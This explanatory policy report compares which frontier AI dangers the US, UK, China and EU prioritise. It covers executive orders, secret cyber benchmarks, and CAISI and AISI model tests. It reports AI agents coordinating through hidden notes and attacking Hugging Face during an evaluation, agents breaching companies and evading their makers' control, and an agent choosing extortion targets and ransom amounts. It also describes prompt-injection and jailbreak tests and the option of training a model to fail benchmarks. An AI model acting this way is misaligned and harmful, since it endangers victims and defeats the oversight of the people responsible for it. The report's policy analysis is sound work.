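# Which frontier AI dangers the US, China, the EU and the UK put first, and whether they could share one list of hazards

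## How can one tell which AI harms a government puts first?

"Frontier AI" usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the agents that developers build on them. A general-purpose model handles many kinds of task, from translation to programming. An agent is one of these models connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can carry out a long job step by step. The same model can help both a pharmacist and a fraudster, so a government that wants to guard against harm has to choose which harms to look for.

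In November 2023 the United States, China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and more than twenty other countries signed a joint declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an expert review that grew out of that meeting, the signatories singled out misuse, problems of control and cybersecurity as dangers of frontier AI, and also recognised effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. Since then each of the four has written its own rules, tests and advice, and it is not obvious that they start from the same harms. Comparing them requires a few terms that officials and researchers often confuse, and a single case helps to distinguish them.

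### One attack on a hospital

A harm pathway is the chain that runs from a source, through a capability and an event, to a harm. Suppose a criminal gang uses an AI agent to break into a hospital's network and install ransomware, which locks the patient records so that the gang can demand money for the key. This pathway has five links. The first is the actor, the gang, and the second is the model's capability to find weak points in a network, steal passwords and write code that spreads between machines. The third is the model's output, in this case the working script and the ransom note. The fourth is the event, when the hospital's systems go down. The fifth is the harm to people, which could include cancelled operations, leaked records and deaths.

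Most of the steps in an AI-run extortion attack are already on record. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal who used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, against at least 17 organisations, including some in healthcare and the emergency services. The agent scanned for targets, collected passwords and broke into networks. The criminal also let it choose which data to steal and how much to demand, which was sometimes more than $500,000. The criminal threatened to publish the stolen data instead of locking the victims' files.

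*Hacked to Pieces*, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, measures the harm at the end of the chain. It links a database of ransomware attacks on American healthcare providers from 2016 to 2021 to claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, and compares attacked hospitals with others in the same state. According to the abstract of the published version, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), patient volume fell by 17–24 percent in the first week of an attack. In-hospital mortality rose by 34–38 percent among patients who were already in the hospital when the attack began. The gangs of those years worked without today's models, so the study doesn't show what AI adds at the beginning of the chain.

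A hazard is something that could cause harm, named without any claim about how likely or severe that harm is. Safety engineers use the word for things like high voltage or a dangerous pathogen. Sources disagree about what the hazard is in a cyberattack that uses AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats the model's capability as the hazard. A model that can attack networks can also help to defend them, and harm follows only when somebody uses that skill to attack. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues defines a hazard as an event or activity that could cause harm, which makes the attack itself the hazard. Two governments could therefore both list "cyber" as a hazard, with one meaning the capability and the other the attack.

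Risk combines likelihood and severity, and the mortality figures measure severity. For likelihood, McGlave and colleagues count 163 hospitals hit in six years, roughly four percent of all those in the United States, or less than one in a hundred a year. Journal of AHIMA's *AI agents are changing ransomware attacks on healthcare organizations* cites a 2022 study in which 44.4 percent of the identified attacks on healthcare disrupted care. AI's contribution to the risk is the change it makes to figures like these.

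Older industries set safety limits by likelihood and severity. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives this example and finds that AI developers mostly rely instead on capability thresholds, which are levels of performance that trigger extra safeguards. These thresholds don't specify how likely harm is. Strictly speaking, a list of AI "risks" without likelihoods or severities is a list of hazards, and readers can't tell from it which item its writers fear most.

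A threat model describes who or what might cause harm, how, and to whom, and is used to decide what to test and guard against. The right tests depend heavily on the actor. If the worry is a gang with little skill, testers should find out how far a model can carry a beginner; Anthropic reports a seller of ransomware who could not get the encryption to work without Claude. That test is irrelevant if the worry is a foreign intelligence service. The actor may also be a mix of people and AI, as in the attack on a group of British schools described in *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate* (Coker, 2026). Or there may be no attacker at all. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) mentions rogue agents that breached companies in the summer of 2026. Because of such cases, Chin avoids the term "threat model", which implies an enemy to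 security specialists. The EU's code for general-purpose models uses "risk modelling" for similar reasons. "Threat model" is still the usual phrase in AI safety, and it is harmless as long as "who or what" can include the model itself.

Last, a hazard taxonomy is an ordered list of hazards with definitions and rules for sorting cases into them. The rules are the hard part because one case can fit several hazards. The hospital attack could go under cyberattack (the means), privacy (the leaked records) or critical infrastructure (the target). Without a rule, two officials may file it in different places, or one may count it three times. Ziosi and colleagues, citing earlier work, also warn that taxonomies reduce blind spots but can give a misleading sense that the list is complete.

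### Where on the chain a government can watch

Each government can monitor just one step in the pathway, choosing one where it has staff, legal powers or established practice. The table shows four options for the hospital case.

| What the government watches | What it would ask about the hospital attack | What it would tend to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The capability | Can this model break into a defended network? | Harm that depends on how people deploy the model, or on how the hospital runs |
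| The output | Does the service refuse to write the malicious code or the ransom note? | A series of innocent-looking requests that add up to an attack |
| The user | Who holds the account, and can police or the provider stop them? | Someone who runs a downloaded model on a private machine |
| The effect on people's rights | Whose records leaked, and who received worse care? | The chance to act early, since much of the evidence comes after the event |

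The difference between the top and bottom rows matters most for what follows. Ziosi and colleagues argue that criteria built on capabilities suit some harms poorly, for example risks to fundamental rights (in EU law, the rights that the EU Charter protects, such as privacy and non-discrimination). The hospital study by McGlave and colleagues illustrates this, because it found that the rise in deaths was most pronounced at severely affected hospitals and among Black patients. No test of a model's hacking skill could have revealed the racial disparity, which arises inside the hospital after the hacking. A government that tests only capabilities may care about unequal treatment and still have no way to detect it.

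The bodies that do the watching are these.

- In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. It belongs to NIST, the standards institute of the Commerce Department, and replaced the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025. NIST now lists it as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but the older initials are the ones on its work up to at least May 2026.
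- In the United Kingdom, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that went by the name AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests frontier models.
- In China, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online services, and the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, writes technical standards under its guidance.
- In the European Union, the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models.

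### Which evidence counts for most

Officials can express concern about every AI harm, but they will spend money, or make companies spend it, on fewer of them. Spending is therefore better evidence of a government's priorities. The types of evidence below are ranked on that basis, roughly from strongest to weakest.

1. Duties with penalties. Somebody had to push the rule through against opposition, companies bear its cost, and the state can punish those who break it. The fines in the EU AI Act for makers of general-purpose models are of this kind.
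2. Checks before release. A government that makes a company test for a harm before the public can use its product accepts some delay to its own industry for the sake of that harm. China's generative AI standard, with its list of things to test for, bears on this.
3. Tests that the government funds. Companies may be free to ignore the results, but skilled staff and computing time are scarce, and a team that spends a year on biological weapons has not spent it on something else.
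4. Voluntary frameworks and guidance. Companies can decline to follow them, and adding one more harm to the text costs the drafters a sentence.
5. Speeches.

Some instruments fall between the categories. A US executive order, such as Executive Order 14409, binds federal agencies and affects companies mainly through them. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they meet binding duties, so it deserves more weight than an ordinary guideline.

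This ranking of evidence has weaknesses. Laws take years to pass, so the strongest evidence is often the oldest, and a new concern will appear in speeches and test programmes long before the law sets fines for it. The ranking also makes countries hard to compare. Ziosi and colleagues note that Britain sorts AI by sector, whereas the EU Act sorts it by level of risk. A search for penalties in a general AI law would therefore make Britain seem unconcerned about any AI harm. It is safer to rank the evidence within each government first and then compare governments.

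Secrecy is a more serious difficulty, and it currently affects the United States most. In August 2026, according to Stanciuc, the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing the hacking ability of advanced models. In September CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had not published it. The testing unit has also stopped publishing its research, as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November, and PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) adds that officials there were recently asked to report informally to an office of the White House. Outsiders can tell that Washington cares about hacking, but they know much less about what else the tests cover.

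Counting how often each harm appears in official documents is a weak way to tell which ones a government puts first. In a draft guideline on the misuse of AI models, NIST named chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, offensive cyberattacks, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images in a single sentence, so a count would score them equally. But NIST now lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the risks its testing unit should concentrate on, and leaves out the abusive images.

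Counting is also less reliable because the same term can mean different things in different documents. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" for problems such as labour market disruption, while the EU AI Act uses it for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The glossary in Bengio and colleagues' review notes this difference.

Leaving a harm out of an AI document doesn't necessarily mean that it is considered unimportant. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* omits bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition covered, because its scope was narrowed to risks that arise at the frontier, partly to complement a United Nations panel with a wider brief. Governments also divide their work. American AI policy can leave out intimate images because Congress dealt with them separately in the Take It Down Act of 2025,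 which makes it a crime to publish such images without consent, including AI-generated ones. It can leave out stolen patient records because American hospitals already have a legal duty to report breaches of health data.

When an AI policy omits a harm because another law covers it, that law may apply to only part of the chain of events that leads to the harm. A law against hacking applies to a gang that steals records, but not to a developer who releases a model that can hack, and a duty to report breaches begins only after the records are stolen. It is therefore necessary to check which link the other law covers and whether anyone oversees the rest.

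There is some reason to doubt the usual summary of the four positions, in which the US and UK worry about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control (people no longer being able to direct, correct or stop an AI system), China about social stability, and the EU about rights. On this view, the US and UK focus on what a model can do, China on what it outputs, and the EU on how it affects people. By Chin's account, the EU's code for general-purpose models concentrates on cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) dangers, loss of control and harmful manipulation, which is much closer to the list attributed to the US and UK than to a list of rights. The Chinese classification Chin describes includes real-world dangers as well as "cognitive" and ethical ones. The summary holds only if the duties, pre-release checks and funded tests of 2025 and 2026 match the priorities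 it assigns to each government, whatever ministers have said in speeches.

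## What does the US government treat as the main danger?

The three dangers usually attributed to the US government (weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control) come from an executive order that is no longer in force. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large general-purpose model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. It gave three examples of what such a model might do: make it much easier for non-experts to build or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, or evade human control through deception.

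The order also required companies to report any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to the Commerce Department, along with the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations, so the drafters seem to have wanted the earliest warning about biological dangers. Other parts of the order dealt with discrimination, privacy and jobs.

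President Donald Trump revoked President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on 20 January 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes an apparent shift since then from "AI safety", such as building human values into models, to "AI security", such as protecting systems from cyberattack.

The shift was already visible in *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025. The plan listed cyberattacks and CBRN and explosive weapons as national security risks of the most powerful models and called for CAISI to test for them. It also proposed that federally funded laboratories buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. It no longer listed loss of control as a danger but kept it as a research topic, partly because the armed forces can't rely on systems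 whose behaviour they can't predict. The plan imposed no duties on developers, and a later White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, summarised it only as a call to examine and remove onerous regulations.

### Executive Order 14409

In the spring of 2026 the administration moved back towards oversight. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that CAISI had signed testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated its older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. Officials also reportedly considered making reviews mandatory but dropped the idea before Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

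The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is nearly all about computer security. Section 2 gives federal agencies 30 days to start strengthening their own networks. It also sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. Rural hospitals and other bodies are supposed to get better defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate. Section 4 tells the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

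Section 3 deals with the models, and it works in four steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks) and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, consulting NIST and others, build a classified benchmarking process. This is a secret way of measuring how well a model can hack. They also fix the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
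2. The director of the NSA decides whether a given model has reached that level, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials.
3. A developer who chooses to take part gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners get early access so that they can secure critical infrastructure.
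4. Agencies may not treat the section as authority for any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may itself come well before the public release. The arrangement is only partly voluntary. Breaking Defense (2026) points out that developers can decline to hand over a model but can't opt out of the NSA's assessment, and that the agency might not tell them the result. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that being labelled a covered frontier model "isn't voluntary at all". The label doesn't oblige a company to do anything under the order, but it could matter to customers, insurers and officials deciding on contracts.

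The threshold in the first step concerns cyber capability alone. A model that could guide a beginner through producing a dangerous virus but was mediocre at hacking would clearly have counted as dangerous under Biden's order, but the NSA director would have no ground for designating it under Trump's. The same is true of a model that deceives its operators, unless it also hacks well. The strongest models tend to be strong at many things, so a cyber test may catch most of the models that are worrying for other reasons. But they would get extra scrutiny because they can hack, and the order does not ask anyone to examine them for other dangers.

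CAISI's brief still includes other dangers, such as biosecurity and chemical weapons. Three days after the order, Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. According to a Congressional Research Service briefing, it requires the systems that defence and intelligence agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". This requirement addresses loss of control, but it covers systems the government buys for itself rather than those companies release. According to the same briefing, the administration also required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model, again over advanced cyber capability.

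Judging by the evidence from 2026, the US government treats hacking as the main AI danger by a wide margin. This choice is defensible. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a study by Congress's auditors at the GAO, lists attacks that have already happened. In February, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to break into devices protected by weak passwords, and in June, investigators found a laboratory where AI agents tested malicious code against security products. There is no comparable record for AI-assisted biological weapons. The difference in records suggests that AI-assisted hacking is more likely, but a pathogen could do far more damage than a ransomware gang.

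### The framework of August 2026

The White House met the order's 1 August deadline for the voluntary framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), but kept the text private and would not say who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. An official told Axios that the framework being unclassified didn't mean the government would broadcast it to everyone.

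Outsiders know about the framework mainly from people who attended a White House meeting on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published that day, reported that the framework defines a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define those capabilities or risks. "National security risks" could cover more than hacking, so the framework may allow officials to consider weapons as well. If so, their authority comes from a phrase that the companies can't interpret. During a review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, the developer would log who uses it, and the developer's employees would have limited access.

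The framework does not cover open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, observes that this leaves out the models that worry Washington most, those released by the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. A voluntary American review was never likely to attract Chinese developers, so the exclusion has more practical effect on American open models. A company cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, so a check before release matters more for open models than for the closed ones the framework covers.

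The timing of reviews is another weakness, because officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to release. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was using to evaluate an unreleased model attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. Nolan reports that OpenAI's security researchers traced the incident to early May, when agents struggling with their assigned security tasks began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. Over time they shared partial attack code and divided up the work. Nobody had submitted the model for release, so a review in the 30 days before release would have come too late. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that the framework also has no process for companies to publicly disclose such incidents when they happen before release.

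In late August the NSA's deputy director gave a speech describing the agency's role in the programme, without naming the participating companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). In September, after further reports of AI systems evading their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. ABC News found that his administration had not explained how it would monitor the pact. Trump has also created a body called the Super Intelligence Force and commissioned a report on risks from his council of science advisers. Loss of control has thus regained the president's attention, but only through voluntary promises and a commissioned report, whereas hacking has a test and an agency in charge of it.

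### The argument over secrecy

The case for a secret benchmark is fairly strong. Attackers could use a detailed set of published hacking tests to evaluate and improve their own systems, as Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) acknowledges. A developer who knew the tasks in advance could train a model on them, or train it to fail them to avoid the designation.

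These reasons apply to the test questions, but they don't obviously apply to the definition of a covered model, the rules for handling a company's secrets or the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, all of which the administration has also withheld. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September, but the government then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

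Both supporters and opponents of regulation have criticized this arrangement. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, complained that a rulebook known only to technology companies "doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Nolan also reports that smaller companies worry customers may prefer closed models that look "government-approved", and that only a handful of large firms were present when officials discussed the terms.

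The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises a more technical objection, that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside with the relevant expertise can catch a mistake. This is slightly overstated, since the Treasury and CISA help design the benchmark, but they belong to the same administration, and the director alone makes the final decision. The GAO also concluded in November that there are no widely accepted criteria for evaluating the offensive or defensive cyber capabilities of generative AI, so an outsider can't even make a good guess at where the NSA has drawn its line.

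The federation proposes keeping the benchmark classified and having federally funded research centres check the evaluation standards. Centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory already hold defence contracts and have secure facilities. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, and government agencies would still make the decision. An extra assessor would add delay and expense, and the centres depend on the Defense Department for much of their work, which limits their independence from the people they would be checking. Even so, under the proposal a second examiner could be added while the questions stay secret.

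Another option is to move the work to a civilian agency. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, argues that oversight belongs "where it can be seen and questioned". The obvious candidate is CAISI, which published much of what it found until the summer of 2026.

### What CAISI measured in Chinese models

CAISI's public test reports deal largely with Chinese models. When NIST published the unit's evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, it said CAISI's tasks include assessing the capabilities and adoption of foreign AI systems, the state of international competition, and possible security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI.

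For that evaluation CAISI ran three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some its own. The best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every one. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20 percent more of the problems. Two security tests produced larger differences. In the first, testers planted malicious instructions in material that an AI agent had to read while working for a user. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on the American frontier models, and in the simulation some of them sent phishing emails or stole passwords. In the second, testers made openly malicious requests using a common "jailbreak", wording that gets a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. DeepSeek's model answered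 94 percent of them, against 8 percent for the American models.

CAISI also asked the models about subjects on which the Chinese Communist Party promotes its own account of events, and counted the answers that repeated narratives CAISI judged inaccurate or misleading. DeepSeek's models gave such answers four times as often as the American ones. The ratio alone does not show whether these answers were common. It also depends on what CAISI counts as misleading, and the agency's stated purpose includes securing American leadership in AI.

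The next results suggest that censorship depends heavily on the language of the question. NIST reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese, about as much as the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested, but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. An American using it in English would seldom have noticed the censorship. Few people were using the model, and a month after release it had a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads as DeepSeek's R1 had at the same age. These findings fit poorly with Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI*, which cites five CAISI reports as evidence of "deep ideological alignment" with the Chinese Communist Party and argues for direct action to degrade China's AI developers. Its point about weak safeguards has firmer support, since CAISI's testers asked one DeepSeek model to assist with hacking and online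 fraud, and it never refused.

The US government also looks at what models say, which complicates the idea that Americans focus on capabilities and the Chinese on outputs. When CAISI measured state narratives, it was testing what a model says about politics. In July 2025, Trump barred federal agencies from using models with what the White House called "ideological biases or social agendas". Both measures reach less far than a rule for AI services offered to the public would, since CAISI's test produces only a report and Trump's ban governs only procurement.

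By the summer of 2026 the published work had concentrated on hacking. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 8 July. It rated the model as similar in overall capabilities to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and in cyber capabilities to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. GLM-5.2 would help develop attack code. In the full report, CAISI adds that the strength of safeguards against such help matters less for open-weight models, because anyone who runs one on their own machines can get around them.

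The unit and the UK's AISI then tested Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered only hacking. Given initial access to a simulated company network and told to attack, Kimi K3 completed the whole intrusion. The testers concluded that it could autonomously attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems". As TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* explains, the network contained a deliberate attack path, had no defenders and imposed no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result doesn't show how much danger a well-run company faces. The test conditions are closer to those at a hospital with old software and no security team.

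The Chinese models did much worse on harder tasks. Leading American models achieved full exploits, which let an attacker run any code on the target, in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 achieved none, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. So whether Chinese models are four months behind in hacking or much further behind depends on the test. This is a reason to publish tests where possible, and to be cautious about a threshold that rests on a single secret test.

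### The limits on CAISI's reports

On 9 June 2026, a week after the order, Amrith Ramkumar of the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, unnamed sources said officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration put the order into effect.

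Members of both parties objected. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, praised the unit for showing publicly how Chinese models compare with American ones, and asked the White House to let it publish its research where possible. Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*, cites Ramkumar's story as the source of the concern. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) announced the request on 30 June, and the reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 followed within weeks, so the pause was not complete, at least for Chinese models. In August Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, wrote to the Commerce Department to ask why CAISI had removed documents about its agreements with companies and why it refused to publish its findings on content manipulation by Chinese AI. Khanna (2026), in *Khanna letter to Commerce on CAISI*, also blames the White House for ousting two of the unit's leaders. ABC News differs slightly, reporting that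 the first lost the job within days of being hired in April and the second resigned a few months later.

CAISI has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. That makes the United States look half-hearted about testing, but the figure excludes whatever the NSA spends on its classified benchmark, which may well be more. Some people quoted by ABC News think closer ties to the White House could bring CAISI more money and prominence, while others fear that officials will soften its findings to suit the industry. More money might not be enough. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that no statute sets out the unit's responsibilities, so a president can change them at will.

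### The states and Congress

The strongest American duties on frontier developers come from the states, and they rest on a different list of dangers. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing "catastrophic risk" and to follow it, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of these forms:

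- the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar. The legislature first set the threshold for harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, but it and Governor Kathy Hochul then agreed on amendments that brought the act closer to California's. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, while California normally allows 15 days.

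These definitions are much closer to Biden's revoked order than to Trump's. They are also narrower than the federal approach on cyberattacks, because they exclude any attack that a human directs or that falls short of mass casualties or enormous losses.

| | Weapons | Cyberattack | Loss of control | Duty on developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 (2023, revoked) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Report large models and test results |
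| AI Action Plan (2025) | Yes | Yes | As a research topic | None |
| Order 14409 (2026) | No | The only criterion | No | None |
| SB 53 (2025) | Yes | If the model acts without meaningful oversight | Yes | Publish and follow a safety plan, report incidents |

The federal order would cover the gang's attack on the hospital. California's SB 53 probably would not, since people chose the victim and a single hospital is unlikely to reach the threshold. If a model can teach a beginner to make a virus, SB 53 would require its developer to plan for that danger, but the federal order would not cover it.

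Congress could settle the difference. The Congressional Research Service mentions a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, which would outline transparency and assessment frameworks and security testing for frontier models. It also cites the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which would require evaluation of certain models before deployment, so at least some members of Congress want to test for harms usually seen as a European concern. Neither is binding yet. Meanwhile, in December 2025 the president signed an order against what the White House calls an inconsistent and costly set of state rules. The order directed the Attorney General to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The administration is trying to narrow the role of the states, whose laws require developers to plan for weapons and loss of control, though its own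 order does not require such planning.

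## What does the UK test frontier models for?

The British government's first list of frontier AI risks went well beyond weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It appeared in *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper that officials prepared for the Bletchley meeting of November 2023. The paper sorts risks under three headings. "Societal harms" covers a degraded information environment, disruption to jobs, and bias. "Misuse" covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and deliberate disinformation. The third heading is loss of control. The paper does not rank the three, and the government attached a note that it did not represent official policy.

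The paper describes two ways in which people could lose control. They might hand a growing number of important decisions to AI systems until taking them back became too costly, or the systems might actively seek influence. In the second case, a system would need both a tendency to reduce human control and the ability to do so despite people trying to stop it. The paper reports that many experts thought this very unlikely, while many others feared a permanent catastrophe.

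The AI Safety Institute opened the same month. According to eWeek, its stated goal was to "explore all the risks", including social harms, and Meyer (2025) describes misinformation and bias as a partial focus of its early work. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) explained that the institute would concentrate on "serious AI risks with security implications", by which he meant chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. Kyle also told the institute to test models from any country, open or closed, and warned that some dangers might come from the models themselves, so loss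 of control stayed on its list of risks.

### How the work divides

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and a press release from the UK government (2025) describes its testing team as the biggest of any government-backed AI body. For its first two years, AISI shared results mainly inside government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its first public overview, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, was published in December 2025. The report draws on tests of more than 30 models but doesn't break down staff or money by subject. Counting how many of its 25 charts cover each subject gives a rough substitute.

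| Subject | What AISI measures | Charts |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and biology | Scientific knowledge, laboratory instructions and troubleshooting, compared with PhD-level experts | 5 |
| Cyber | Finding and exploiting flaws, and attacking a simulated network | 4 |
| Safeguards | How much effort it takes to get past a company's protections | 3 |
| Loss of control | Whether models can copy themselves | 2 |
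| Societal effects | Political persuasion, emotional reliance, AI agents in finance | 6 |
| Criminal misuse | Nothing published here | 0 |
| General progress | Long software tasks, overall capability, the gap between open and closed models | 5 |

Societal effects have the most charts, which is surprising because the institute had just put "security" in its name. But the number of charts is a poor measure of effort. AISI can safely publish a survey of voters, whereas it withholds the details of its most dangerous tests, and its crime team was less than a year old. The count shows that the institute did not abandon social questions in 2025, but its most prominent results of 2026 are nearly all about hacking.

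### Weapons

In chemistry and biology, AISI wants to know how much a model can help someone with little training. It first tested knowledge, writing two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each. People with doctorates or similar experience scored 38 percent in biology and 48 percent in chemistry. Models overtook the biologists in 2024, and by late 2025 the best scored about 60 percent higher than the biologists.

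Somebody who knows the science may still fail in a laboratory, so AISI also asks models for protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Graders score each one out of ten, and a score below five means an essential part is missing. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024, and AISI checked some by carrying them out. It then gave people the same kind of task. Non-experts who used a frontier model to write a protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This is a ratio of odds, not of success rates, so if one in five of the internet group had succeeded, a little over half of the AI group would have.

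Turning a feasible written protocol into a weapon still takes much more work. AISI reports that in its internal studies novices with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. The second finding is weak evidence that the model helped, because keener or more careful novices may have asked more questions. The models could find the DNA sequences needed to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, but struggled to join them in the right order.

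AISI tests whether it can get past the safeguards companies use to block dangerous requests. In every system it has tested, it has found a "universal jailbreak", a method that works across many kinds of forbidden request, but the effort required has risen. An expert needed ten minutes to get answers about biological misuse from one model, but more than seven hours and a new technique to get them from another released six months later. Outside biology, the protections were usually much weaker. AISI found almost no relationship between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack. The strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much work the developer has put into them.

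### Hacking

AISI runs two kinds of cyber test. In a "capture the flag" exercise, the model has to break into a small target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In a "cyber range", it has to link many steps to attack a simulated network, as a real intruder would. In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9 percent of the capture-the-flag tasks suited to someone with about a year of experience. By the end of 2025, the best completed half, and one model had completed some tasks that call for ten years' experience.

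Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved expert-level tasks 73 percent of the time. No model had solved any before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a cyber range in which taking over a corporate network requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

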